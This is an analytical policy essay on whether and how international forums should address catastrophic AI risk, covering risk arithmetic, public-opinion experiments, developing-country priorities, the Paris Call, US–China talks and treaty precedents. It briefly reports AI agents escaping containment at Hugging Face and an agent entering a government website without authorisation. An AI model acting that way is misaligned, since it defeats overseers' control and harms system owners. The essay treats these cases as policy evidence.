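Suppose an AI catastrophe would kill 800 million people, about a tenth of humanity, and has a 1% chance of happening in the next ten years. If a diplomatic effort removed a thousandth of that risk, taking it from 1% to 0.999%, it would save 8,000 lives in expectation (800 million × 0.01 × 0.001). If the same effort would save 2,000 lives for certain when spent on present harms, it is better spent on the catastrophic risk.

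The table shows the expected number of lives saved under other assumptions. The figure to beat is still 2,000.

| Chance of catastrophe in ten years | Effort removes 1/1,000 of the risk | Effort removes 1/10,000 of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40,000 | 4,000 |
| 1% | 8,000 | 800 |
| 0.1% | 800 | 80 |

Catastrophic risk ranks higher in three of the six cells and lower in the other three. In general, it ranks higher if the chance of catastrophe, multiplied by the share of that chance the effort removes, is greater than 1 in 400,000, but nobody can measure the chance or the share.

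People argue mostly about the first. The 5% in the top row matches the median answer in a survey of machine learning researchers that Hoes and Gilardi (2025) cite in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. But those researchers were estimating the chance that human-level AI would lead to outcomes such as human extinction, not the chance of a catastrophe by 2036.

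How much the diplomatic effort would reduce the risk gets much less attention than how likely the catastrophe is, but it matters just as much. If the effort produces a resolution that doesn't change what any developer does, it removes none of the risk, and its expected benefit is zero however likely the catastrophe is. A sceptic about the UN can therefore agree with the most worried scientists about the danger and still reject the case for devoting diplomatic effort to it there.

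The result also depends on the assumed size of the catastrophe. With 10 million deaths, the lowest threshold that researchers use, every figure in the table falls by a factor of 80, and catastrophic risk ranks lower in all six cells. With extinction, and with future generations included, the numbers become so large that catastrophic risk ranks higher at almost any probability. I take this as a warning about the method as much as about extinction.

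Finally, the example counts lives, but most present harms do not kill. For example, a bank's software may wrongly refuse a woman a loan, or classmates may share a fake nude image of a teenager. Comparing these harms with a small chance of mass death requires a value judgement, which arithmetic can't provide.

### Guesswork and urgency

The first objection to including catastrophic risk is that the probabilities are guesses. A commentary in The Wire Science called the risk low on the grounds that there is no obvious path from models that predict the next word, sound or pixel to an AI that could form a hostile intent or get around every effort to contain it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face weakened this argument, because they got past their containment without any hostile intent that anyone has identified. But the break-in was far from a catastrophe, and any probability given for one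 is still a guess.

Governments do act on risks of unknown probability. The Assembly named the accidental use of nuclear weapons as a possible result of AI errors without estimating how likely it was. Forecasts about jobs are guesses too, and nobody proposes to keep employment off the agenda for that reason. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, Britain's House of Lords took a middle position. It called apocalyptic concerns exaggerated and did not want them to distract policymakers, but one of its committees said that catastrophic risks could not be ruled out and that there were no early-warning indicators. If so, looking for such indicators would be a sensible and fairly cheap first step.

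The second objection is that attention is scarce and other harms are happening now. Global Partners Digital's *Drawing the Line* (2026) describes fabricated facts, deepfakes and manipulative chatbots as "not a distant risk but a present reality", with the worst cases involving young or vulnerable people. In World Vision's joint statement *The inaugural Global Dialogue on AI Governance must deliver for children* (2026), child rights organisations asked governments to put children's rights at the centre of AI governance. The Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries, worries about job losses in countries with little social protection.

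Critics also suspect the motives of people who warn of extinction. The Wire Science argued that drawing attention to a hypothetical threat is far easier for the heads of AI companies than dealing with the harm their products already do. That may well be true of some of them, but it does not make the threat less real, and scientists with no company to protect have given the same warning.

A better answer to the point about urgency is that catastrophic harms need international attention more than present ones do. If an employer in Brazil uses a biased hiring system, a Brazilian court can order the employer to stop, but it cannot easily stop a laboratory in California from training a model that might escape. A meeting of 193 governments may therefore have more reason to take up the less urgent harm. This argument is weaker for countries whose courts and regulators cannot handle AI cases, and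 it does not apply to deepfakes, which also cross borders.

### Does one worry crowd out the other?

Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether stories about extinction make people care less about present harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They registered their hypotheses in advance.

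Each participant in a treatment group saw five headlines with short opening texts. One group read about existential risks, another about immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, and a third about AI's benefits. A control group saw no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that only the content would differ between groups. Across the three studies, participants rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how large the impact would be.

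The existential headlines raised participants' ratings of AI's capacity to cause existential harm by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale in both the first and third studies. They did not reliably reduce concern about immediate harms, and in the first study they slightly increased it. One result from the second study did point towards distraction. People who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. There was no such effect in the third study. Even after reading about extinction, participants thought AI more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

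Gilardi concluded that public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or'", according to the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*. The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* went further and treated as untrue the claim that concern about catastrophic risk distracts from present harms.

The evidence is good for newspaper readers, though it comes from two rich countries and from 2024, before AI agents had broken into anything well known. It is much weaker for diplomats. Participants could give both kinds of risk a high score, whereas an official planning a two-day meeting has to divide the hours between them. Diplomats also follow instructions from their capitals, whatever their own worries. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise says that the experiments are evidence against distraction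 in individuals but leave open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and regulatory attention. It also reports the opposing argument of Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, that influential governance agendas can create a "visibility gap" around documented harms.

The UN's record contains one case in which catastrophic risk may have displaced other concerns, when the Scientific Panel added loss of control to the subjects it had announced for its briefs. The Panel was responding to an event, and the addition does not show that the other briefs suffered. Otherwise, development and present harms have mostly crowded out catastrophic risk at the UN. The co-chairs of the Global Dialogue left catastrophe out of their areas of convergence, and the hosts of a summit on AI safety in Barbados ended it by asking mainly for investment in poorer countries' capacity.

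There is also a tactical reason to keep present harms prominent. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who study how to win public support for AI governance, argue that messages about extinction have not produced lasting mobilisation, and that concern rises when people hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. A government that wants voters to back rules on frontier AI may do better to start with those subjects.

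### What states stressed in September 2026

Closing the General Assembly's annual General Debate on 28 September, its president, Khalilur Rahman, said that 128 of 194 speakers had raised AI, compared with five delegations four years earlier, according to Global Issues' *The Takeaway Day 6* (2026). He added that more delegations had discussed AI than climate change or human rights. His spokesperson's preliminary figures conflict with the climate comparison. News' *60% of leaders mention AI at UN General Assembly speech* (2026) reports that over 60% of speakers mentioned AI and nearly three-quarters raised climate challenges.

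A count of mentions also includes people who mentioned AI to dismiss the worry. It presumably includes Trump, who told the Assembly that warnings about AI killing everyone were overblown, and Argentina's president, Javier Milei, who promised "to not regulate preemptively". It is more useful to know what the speakers wanted than how many used the term. The table draws on Jahangir and Hendrix and on Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026).

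| Country | What its speaker stressed about AI |
|---|---|
| Bangladesh | Technology transfer, skills and affordable access |
| Brazil | Regulation of the big technology companies |
| DR Congo | A fund for capacity-building, and its own critical minerals |
| France | Computing power in every region, and the ability to audit models |
| India | Each nation's right to develop its own models |
| Nigeria | Refusal to surrender its technological future "to paranoia" |
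| South Africa | A part for Africa in making the rules |
| South Korea | A fair spread of AI's benefits |
| Türkiye | A UN convention on AI |

None of these passages is about mass death or an AI system that people cannot stop. Journalists chose them from longer speeches, so the omission proves little about any one country's views. Other leaders did press these concerns, among them Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, whose country led the 22-state declaration on human control. Rahman listed control, accountability and equitable access as the prominent themes. But the questions he drew from the speeches were who designs AI, who benefits and who assumes the risks, which suggests that much of the talk of control was about which people and countries control AI.

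### What developing countries ask for

G77's *Statement on behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026), which Uruguay delivered to the Global Dialogue in July, calls AI "first and foremost, a development issue". The group asked for permanent programmes to build capacity, voluntary financing for them, a Dialogue that leads to practical help, and better coordination within the UN. In May it had also asked for better access to data, computing power and the large models that others build on. It did not name a catastrophic risk on either occasion.

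These requests reflect a real gap. A third of humanity is still offline, and Guterres said in July that many developing countries receive "just a trickle" of the private money going into AI, according to Global Issues' *Global AI Governance Cannot Wait As the Digital Divide Widens* (2026). The possible gains are also large. The Straits Times reports a World Bank estimate that AI could give developing countries a century's worth of development in a decade if they quickly close gaps in power, connectivity and skills. The International Monetary Fund's estimate for Sub-Saharan Africa is much smaller, at about 4% more output over ten years under the right circumstances.

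Supporters of inclusion can reply that a catastrophe would hit these countries hardest, since they have the fewest hospitals and cyber response teams. I think this is correct, but outsiders make the argument on these countries' behalf. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* accepts that nobody should wholly downplay existential risk, but objects to calling it the most important risk. It asks whose livelihood is at stake in that fear, and points to misinformation campaigns in Kenya that caused trouble before today's language models existed.

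Developing countries' own requests are a more persuasive reply. The South Centre, which developing countries set up to advise them, repeats in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) that AI is first a development issue. But it also asks that these countries help set "safety approaches and evaluation frameworks" and acquire the means to test and verify AI systems. The G77 said in May that voluntary approaches alone cannot deal with systemic risks. It seems to have had bias and exclusion in mind, but a government that holds this view about discrimination would find it hard to defend relying on voluntary promises about engineered pandemics.

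### Could safety rules shut others out?

Another reason for developing countries to be cautious is that rich countries might use safety as a pretext for restricting their access to AI. The G77 warned in May that restrictions on technology flows could widen the AI divide, and in another statement that month it opposed standards that many countries "may lack the capacity to implement". Pakistan's foreign minister, Mohammad Ishaq Dar, told the Security Council that he took calls to slow frontier AI seriously, but that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping".

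Whether the fear is justified depends on the rule. Anthony Aguirre's *Statement* (2026) for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the race to build superintelligence, is a useful test because its demands are specific. Aguirre wants every country to require licences for AI systems before developers build or release them, make companies liable for harm and executives criminally liable, halt the most dangerous capabilities, and shut out companies that cannot meet basic safety requirements.

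Licences could protect incumbents, because OpenAI could afford the lawyers and tests, while a start-up in Lagos whose product fell under the rule might not. Liability, by contrast, costs the most for companies with the most users. If a small country shut a company out of its market, its own users would suffer unless other suppliers were available. A halt to AI systems that improve themselves would restrict only a few developers, nearly all in the United States and China, but everyone else would wait longer for whatever those systems might have discovered.

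A high licensing threshold would exempt a start-up in Lagos, which would never build a model large enough to need a licence. It wouldn't fully protect people who use models built by others. If governments barred developers from releasing the weights of powerful models, a university in Dhaka could no longer download one and adapt it to Bengali. The South Centre wants more open-source AI for that purpose. Preventing catastrophe and supporting development therefore conflict, but only over the few models dangerous enough to justify withholding their weights.

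CADE's *Global South groups call for greater equity in international AI governance* reports that two campaign groups, the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance, want to apply the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities" to AI. In climate law, this means that all countries share the problem, but the rich ones that did most to cause it must do more. Applied to catastrophic risk, the principle could soften the disagreement, because countries with frontier developers would take on the costly duties and the others would be promised help with testing.

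In the speech with the line about paranoia, Nigeria's vice president also rejected "the false choice between development and climate action" (allAfrica, *Nigeria's Address At 81st United Nations General Assembly (Full Text)*, 2026). His condition was that rich countries supply technology and finance. A similar bargain on AI safety looks possible, although Nigeria has not offered one.

### One set of measures for both?

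Some of the dispute about priorities would disappear if the same measures reduced both present and catastrophic harms, and there is some evidence that they do. A study launched at the expert meeting in Geneva found that efforts in the United States, China, the European Union, India, Brazil, South Africa, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates were converging on measures including testing, evaluation before release, protection of model weights and incident reporting. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that today's AI could affect existential risks that come from other sources. On that view, reducing some present harms also reduces catastrophic risk.

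Work on catastrophic risk and work on present harms overlap most in incident reporting. A regulator could use one form and one office to record both a chatbot that encouraged a child to harm herself and an agent that broke out of a test. Poor countries would gain quickly, because AI systems are already reaching them through vendors and public purchasing faster than their institutions can keep up (Robert Opp of the UN Development Programme, in United Nations, 2026). Accountability also serves both aims, since a company that has to pay for small failures has a reason to prevent large ones.

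Testing for present harms and testing for catastrophic risk overlap less than they seem to. Checking whether a hospital's software misdiagnoses patients with darker skin requires local patients and doctors, while checking whether a model can help someone make a virus requires biosecurity experts and access to the model before its release. A government could fund plenty of one kind of testing without getting any of the other.

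The limits that campaigners propose differ too. The red lines that Global Partners Digital wants first cover mass surveillance, social scoring, predictive policing and manipulation, which are all uses of AI. A developer could respect all of them and still lose control of a model. Limiting the most capable models, meanwhile, would not stop a crude welfare algorithm from wrongly cutting off a family's benefits.

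Catastrophic risk differs from present harms mainly in timing. People can respond to most present harms by complaining, suing and correcting the system, and liability and incident reports depend on this. After a catastrophe, there might be no company able to pay and no chance to correct anything, so incident reports would help only if they captured near misses beforehand. Someone would also need the power to stop a model before release, and a system designed around everyday harms might easily give no one that power. Governments that want one common set of measures would therefore have to name catastrophic risk when they design it, even if they spend most of the money on present harms.

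## Is the UN the right forum, or would a smaller group do better?

Every forum that could handle catastrophic AI risk lacks something important. The UN includes every country that a catastrophe might harm, but its bodies other than the Security Council cannot compel a government or a developer to do anything. The United States and China have authority over most frontier developers, but so far they have promised each other only talks and a channel for reporting incidents.

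The four main options are the UN bodies open to all member states, a group of like-minded governments, an agreement between the United States and China, and a new agency that would inspect AI developers much as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites. China favors the UN. Its foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said in September 2026 that the UN should be the "main channel" for governing AI, according to 聯合新聞網's *中美AI對話 陸外交部：應堅持發揮聯合國主渠道作用*. Many developing countries agree, because they may have no seat outside the UN.

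### What the United States and China agreed

In *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs lists the outcomes of Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States in September 2026. Under the seventh, on AI, the two countries agreed to establish a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI", to hold the next exchange in November, and to set up "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents".

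The American account is a White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). Its wording, which Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) reproduces, is nearly the same as the Chinese list's but has "super intelligence" in place of "AI". The White House adds that the two leaders agreed to use the new term, an agreement the Chinese list does not include.

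This is a promised process on the five-step test. The published terms do not define an incident, set a deadline for reporting one, or cover what happens if a government does not report one. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) describes the summit as ending without a formal AI agreement.

Trade officials lead the dialogue. Vice Premier He Lifeng and the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, set it up under their existing trade talks and had held a first session by late September, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. Both men are senior enough to reach their presidents quickly, but a quarrel over tariffs could interrupt the talks. In November Bessent described a wider agenda than the official terms, saying he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment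 firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that before the channel could work, each government would need a domestic system requiring major companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. The American framework of June 2026 is voluntary. According to Brookings, developers may give the federal government up to 30 days' access to a model before release, and the order expressly rules out licensing.

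The threshold would be contentious, because even the experts who spoke to VOA named different events. Triolo thought a likely trigger was an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI attack that shuts down a hospital. If the government website that an OpenAI agent entered in June had been Chinese instead of Australian, Washington would have had to call Beijing under Triolo's threshold, but probably not under Chan's.

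Li Yan, who heads a technology institute at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, defends the bilateral route. Li describes the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma in which each side speeds up even as calls to slow down grow, because neither will pause alone. If the two governments solved it, they would set an example for everyone else. This is a good argument for starting with two governments, since a pause is easier to arrange when only two have to trust each other. They could also enforce a pause, because their countries dominate the world's AI computing power.

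But they may not want to use that power. In September Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, also quoted by VOA, thought the September results might already be close to the most the relationship could bear. Analysts in The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* pointed to the absence of the private sector. That is a serious gap, because a company will usually know about an escaped agent before its government does.

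### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026 Emmanuel Macron brought together about 50 participants, some by video. They included Bessent and UN representatives, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). The meeting ended with a declaration, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026).

The list of signatories grew quickly. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) has six governments, ten companies and four civil society groups, including Bengio's organisation LawZero. The next day's list, in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), has nine of each:

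- **Governments:** Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom.
- **Companies:** Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia.

Sakana AI, a Japanese company, appears only on the Canadian list. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* noted that the American and Chinese governments, Google and Meta had not signed.

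The signatories promised a common framework for testing frontier models, with a focus on misuse and loss of control, and agreed to publish non-sensitive results in a standard format. Developers committed to disclose their models' known risks and to build mechanisms that can shut a model down, "including during training and internal use". Governments recognised a need to clarify who is liable for large-scale damage, including damage abroad. They also promised secure channels for whistleblowers, and all the signatories recognised the value of sharing timely reports of serious "AI control incidents".

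The shutdown commitment is more specific than anything in the General Assembly's civilian AI resolutions. It specifies who must do what, and it applies before release, when a model might already escape. But it sets no conditions under which a developer must shut a model down, so a company could install the switch and never have to use it. Outside checking is also weak, since developers support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The duty also covers only operations within a developer's control, so it would not cover an agent that had copied itself to outside servers.

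Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, did not object to the declaration's content, but he told Global News, in *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*, that without regulators to follow up, "it will never work". Several companies had not published the frameworks they promised at Seoul, which supports his view. Still, a government that signed in Paris can now put the same duties into its own law, and the companies that signed would look foolish opposing them.

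Some researchers want like-minded states to go much further and develop advanced AI together. In November 2025 the Paris Peace Forum (2025) presented a blueprint by Bengio and several research institutes for countries to pool computing power, data and talent. Such a project would give smaller countries expertise and a developer of their own. It would also add another competitor to a race that Bengio wants to make safer, unless the members agreed to limits that their rivals have not accepted.

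### China's organisation and the safety institutes

China is also building an organisation outside the UN. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). It will be an independent intergovernmental body headquartered in Shanghai. It is not a UN agency, though Guterres attended the signing.

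China's premier, Li Qiang, had proposed WAICO a year earlier. According to the news site Arab48, the founding members include Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with ten African and twelve Asian states. The United States is not a member. The founders' stated aim, to make AI "beneficial, safe and fair", is general, and Xinhua's account mentions no commitment to testing, incident reports or inspections. For now WAICO looks more like a way to spread AI's benefits and Chinese influence than a place to manage catastrophic risk. That could change, and China could contribute a good deal of technical knowledge.

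The expertise that governments do have is mostly in national AI safety institutes. In November 2024, ten founding members, including the United States, Britain, Japan, Kenya and the European Union but not China, launched a network of these institutes. The network has since dropped "safety" from its name and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

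The network can help governments test models in the same way and compare results, and the Paris signatories want it to do this for countries in more regions. It has no authority over developers, so access to their models depends on what each institute negotiates at home. The American institute has agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Brookings. Reaching them all took two years, and a developer without one can refuse access to its models.

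### An agency like the IAEA

OpenAI's leaders proposed something like an IAEA for superintelligence in May 2023, and Guterres said a month later that he would favour an agency of that kind. In 2024 the UN's AI Advisory Body decided not to recommend one yet, but accepted that one might become necessary if the risks got worse.

The attraction of the IAEA model is verification. The IAEA, founded in 1957, sends inspectors to check that governments are not diverting nuclear material to weapons, and can report violations to the Security Council. A country that accepts limits can therefore have some confidence that others are keeping to them. None of the other three options offers this at present.

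The analogy has two large weaknesses. The first is that AI models are harder to count than nuclear material. Uranium is scarce, physical and hard to enrich, and the IAEA measures it by the kilogram, whereas a model is a file. Inspectors could more easily count the chips and data centres used for training, which is plausible for the largest training runs because computing power is concentrated. But a thief who stole a finished model could run it on far less hardware, at a site unknown to inspectors. Even with uranium, inspectors once missed a great deal. Before 1991, Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while they checked the sites it had declared.

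The second weakness is in who has to accept inspections. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons must accept them, but the five recognised nuclear powers need not. An AI treaty that copied this rule would exempt the countries that build frontier models. An AI agency would have to start by inspecting the United States and China, and the nuclear system never managed to do the same with its own great powers.

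| | Universal UN bodies | Like-minded group (Paris Call) | United States and China | Agency like the IAEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | 193 states | 9 governments and 9 companies | 2 states | Open to all; about 180 states belong to the IAEA |
| Speed | Almost 18 months from first consultation to first Dialogue | Signed at a single meeting | Almost 3 years from agreeing to talk to agreeing on a channel | 3.5 years from proposal to founding for the IAEA |
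| Technical expertise | 40 experts who review existing research | Several national institutes and the companies themselves | National institutes in both countries | None until governments fund it |
| Power over the developers that matter | None, unless the Security Council acts | Voluntary promises, without Google, Meta or any Chinese company | High, if both governments choose to use it | Depends on whether both countries join |
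| Ability to verify | None | Independent evaluation "where appropriate" | None promised | Potentially strong for data centres, weak for copied models |

### Should governments build expertise first?

The American objection, which Michael Kratsios put to the Security Council in September, applies to any forum that writes global rules. It can be set out in four steps:

1. Governments that do not understand a technology will regulate the wrong things.
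2. They gain understanding by building expertise at home, close to the developers.
3. Most governments have not built it yet.
4. They should therefore do so before they agree on global rules.

This argument has some merit. A treaty that based its limits on the computing power used in training would be hard to amend if developers found other ways to make models stronger. A delegate whose country has no testing institute also has to rely on others to judge where a limit belongs.

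But the conclusion doesn't follow for every rule, because some rules require less understanding than others. A government needs to know a lot about models to decide which ones are too dangerous to release, but much less to require a company to report that an agent has broken into a hospital's computers. Reporting rules are also one of the main ways governments could acquire the understanding Kratsios asks for. His argument is therefore a better reason to postpone limits than reporting.

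National experts can also miss failures in other countries. An American institute can examine American models, but it learns about a failure in Shanghai only if somebody tells it. The United States has in effect accepted this point by agreeing to a channel with China.

The governments whose rules would matter most are also the furthest along in building expertise. The United States has an institute with access to five leading developers, so it could help write rules now, and waiting for 190 others to catch up would take decades. American policy also does not clearly follow the argument that expertise must come first, since a government that believed it would presumably put its experts at the centre. Brookings notes that the June order does not directly mention testing, gives the standards agency that houses the institute only a consultative role, and leaves unclear whether the new access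 will connect to the institute's evaluations.

### Is the UN too slow?

Almost 18 months passed between the first consultation on resolution 79/325 and the first meeting of the Global Dialogue, while governments decided how to hold it. By the Scientific Panel's figures, the software tasks that AI can complete became 6 to 20 times longer in that time.

Parts of the UN can act quickly, however. The Panel published its brief on loss of control about two months after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. The Security Council ordered every state to act against the financing of terrorism 17 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. In both cases a small body acted under powers it already had. Negotiating a new mandate among 193 governments takes much longer, which is a reason to agree on emergency procedures before an emergency.

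Small groups are not always quick either. Xi and President Joe Biden agreed on an AI dialogue in San Francisco in November 2023, and their governments needed almost three more years to agree on an incident channel. The Paris Call came much faster, seven weeks after the Security Council's meeting on frontier AI, partly because its signatories promised nothing by a particular date. The important comparison is how long each forum takes to change what a developer does, and none has a good record on that.

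### Does a small group lack legitimacy?

The complaint about a smaller group is that a few governments would write rules for a technology that affects everyone. China's foreign ministry makes a version of this complaint. On 16 November its spokeswoman Mao Ning called AI the common wealth of humanity and objected to "closed and exclusive small circles", China News Service reported. She was answering a question about an agreement on AI supply chains between the United States and nine other countries, not about the Paris Call.

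China is not the ideal country to make this complaint, since WAICO has 29 founding members, about 15% of the UN's membership, and the US–China dialogue has two. The complaint still deserves an answer, because Pakistan and the Democratic Republic of the Congo have made similar ones.

The answer depends largely on whom a rule binds. Britain and France do not need Kenya's permission to require companies in their own markets to test models, and Kenya does not need theirs to do the same. But a rule against publishing the weights of powerful models would also restrict users in Kenya, whose government had no say in it. A small group therefore has a much weaker case for deciding what others may have than for restricting its own members.

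Including every government also does not guarantee that everyone affected has a say. Organisers of the Global Dialogue received more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand. According to Brookings, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. People who write submissions are not representative of the world's population, but the gap suggests that a vote of 193 governments would not show what their citizens want.

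A group can also earn some legitimacy by letting others join on equal terms, though newcomers accept wording they did not write. The Paris signatories left their text open to new endorsements, and Bahrain and Sierra Leone signed alongside rich democracies.

### Can the options be joined?

Governments have combined small-group negotiation with the UN before. The United States and the Soviet Union drafted most of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The General Assembly endorsed it in 1968, which opened the way for other states to sign, and the IAEA, which already existed, checked compliance. Even so, the process was slow, and China and France did not join until 1992.

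An incident channel could grow in a similar way. The US and China would define an incident and a reporting threshold, use them for a year or two, and then let other governments subscribe to the same alerts. This would help countries outside the current arrangements. Australia, whose website the OpenAI agent entered in June, is party to neither the US–China channel nor the Paris Call, so it is unclear whether their published terms would have required anyone to warn it.

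Secrecy is the most likely obstacle. Triolo told VOA that the channel's durability would depend on how well the two sides protect sensitive information. A warning sent to 193 governments will not stay secret, and a detailed one might show attackers which flaw to use. The two governments could keep the technical details to themselves and share a short notice with everyone, roughly as states do when they report disease outbreaks to the World Health Organization.

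The political obstacles to working through the UN are greater on the American side than on the Chinese side. Guo Jiakun presented the UN channel and the talks with Washington as compatible, so China has at least accepted the principle of using both. The United States rejects global governance but has agreed to the bilateral talks and sent Bessent to Macron's meeting. A plan that began at the UN would probably lose American support at once, while one that began with two or ten governments might keep it long enough to produce something worth opening to other countries.

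A smaller group might never open to other countries. If a hotline satisfied the United States and China, they would have less reason to accept obligations that other countries could check. Governments could also split into rival blocs around WAICO and Pax Silica, the American-led initiative on supply chains for chips and AI, which had 24 signatories by the summer. So far governments can join both, as Kazakhstan has.

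The Center on International Cooperation suggests that the coalitions and the US–China deal might eventually come together in the UN's universal processes. The Global Dialogue is the obvious place for this, but participants in a Brookings discussion noted that its current mandate allows for only one more session, in May 2027. Governments that want to bring a smaller agreement to all UN members would have to extend the Dialogue or find another forum. One candidate is the G20, which Britain will chair that year. Its members include the United States, China, India, Brazil and South Africa, so talks there could show whether a text that both AI powers accept also suits some of the countries that had no part in writing it.

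## Does general wording lead to binding rules later?

Nearly everything governments have agreed about catastrophic AI risk is general wording or a promise to keep talking. Defenders of this approach call it a first step, because governments that agree on a problem and keep meeting can write rules once they know more. Critics say it is a substitute for binding rules, since a government that has signed something can claim to have acted. Treaty history supports both views. Governments agreed on binding cuts to ozone-depleting chemicals two and a half years after a general treaty on the ozone layer. Binding climate cuts took more than five years, and the next agreement made each country's target voluntary. A treaty has banned biological weapons since the 1970s, but governments still have no system for checking compliance.

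The ozone and climate treaties follow the framework-and-protocol method. Governments first adopt a framework convention that sets out aims, creates regular meetings and allows for later additions. They then negotiate protocols, separate treaties with specific duties that bind only the states that join them. The method lets governments start before they agree on what to do, but nothing forces them to adopt a protocol.

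### Ozone: cuts within three years

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap, stable chemicals used in refrigerators, air conditioners and spray cans. Scientists had shown in the laboratory that such chemicals could destroy ozone, the gas that shields the Earth from harmful ultraviolet rays. But when the treaty talks began, nobody had observed the damage in the atmosphere, according to DeSombre's *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol* (2000).

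The first treaty, the *1985 Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* (Centre for International Law, 1985), is dated 22 March 1985. Its parties must take "appropriate measures" to protect people and the environment, cooperate on research and exchange information. They must also control activities, but only those found to be harmful or likely to be harmful. The convention sets no limit on any chemical, but it lets the parties adopt protocols at their meetings.

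They adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, and it took effect in January 1989. The Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990) reproduces the original limits, which apply to each party's yearly consumption:

- **CFCs from mid-1989:** no more than in 1986.
- **CFCs from July 1993:** no more than 80% of the 1986 level.
- **CFCs from July 1998:** no more than 50% of the 1986 level.
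- **Halons (used in fire extinguishers) from about 1992:** no more than in 1986.

This is an operative provision. It gave each party a duty, set the dates that triggered it, and required yearly reports of production and trade as a modest check. Parties also had to ban imports of the chemicals from countries outside the treaty. Developing countries with low consumption could delay the cuts by ten years, and from 1990 a fund helped them pay for the change.

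The parties could also tighten the limits without a new treaty. Experts had to review the evidence at least every four years, and a two-thirds majority representing at least half of the parties' consumption could then change the cuts for everyone, including those that had voted against the change. The parties soon used this power, and according to DeSombre, the 50% cut became a complete phase-out by 1996.

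It is harder to establish how much the Vienna wording contributed. On 23 May 1985, two months after Vienna, governments at the UN Environment Programme ordered the conference that produced the protocol, according to UNEP's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer Final Act* (1987). DeSombre argues that starting with a general treaty produced a stronger agreement sooner than waiting until governments were ready for cuts would have. But the discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole, published after the Vienna text was complete, also spurred governments on, as IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy* notes. The convention gave them a place to negotiate, and much of the urgency came from the new evidence.

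### Climate: twenty-three years to a temperature

In 1988 Malta proposed that the General Assembly call the climate part of the "common heritage" of mankind, a term that suggests shared ownership. The Assembly settled on "common concern". The preamble to the 1992 UN Framework Convention on Climate Change also calls climate change "a common concern of humankind". The phrase implies that states have a legitimate interest in each other's emissions, but it doesn't oblige any state to reduce its own.

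The UN climate convention aims to prevent "dangerous anthropogenic interference with the climate system" but doesn't define "dangerous". Governments with very different views of the danger could therefore join, much as they could sign a declaration at Bletchley that referred to "risks of shared concern".

At their first annual conference, in Berlin in 1995, the parties agreed that the convention's commitments were inadequate and gave themselves two years to negotiate stronger ones. The resulting Kyoto Protocol of December 1997 required industrialised countries as a group to cut their emissions to about 5% below the 1990 level between 2008 and 2012. A country that missed its target would have to make up the shortfall, plus 30%, in the next period. Kyoto had all four parts of an operative provision, but it took effect only in February 2005, almost 13 years after governments adopted the convention.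 The United States signed it but never ratified it, and China and India had no targets.

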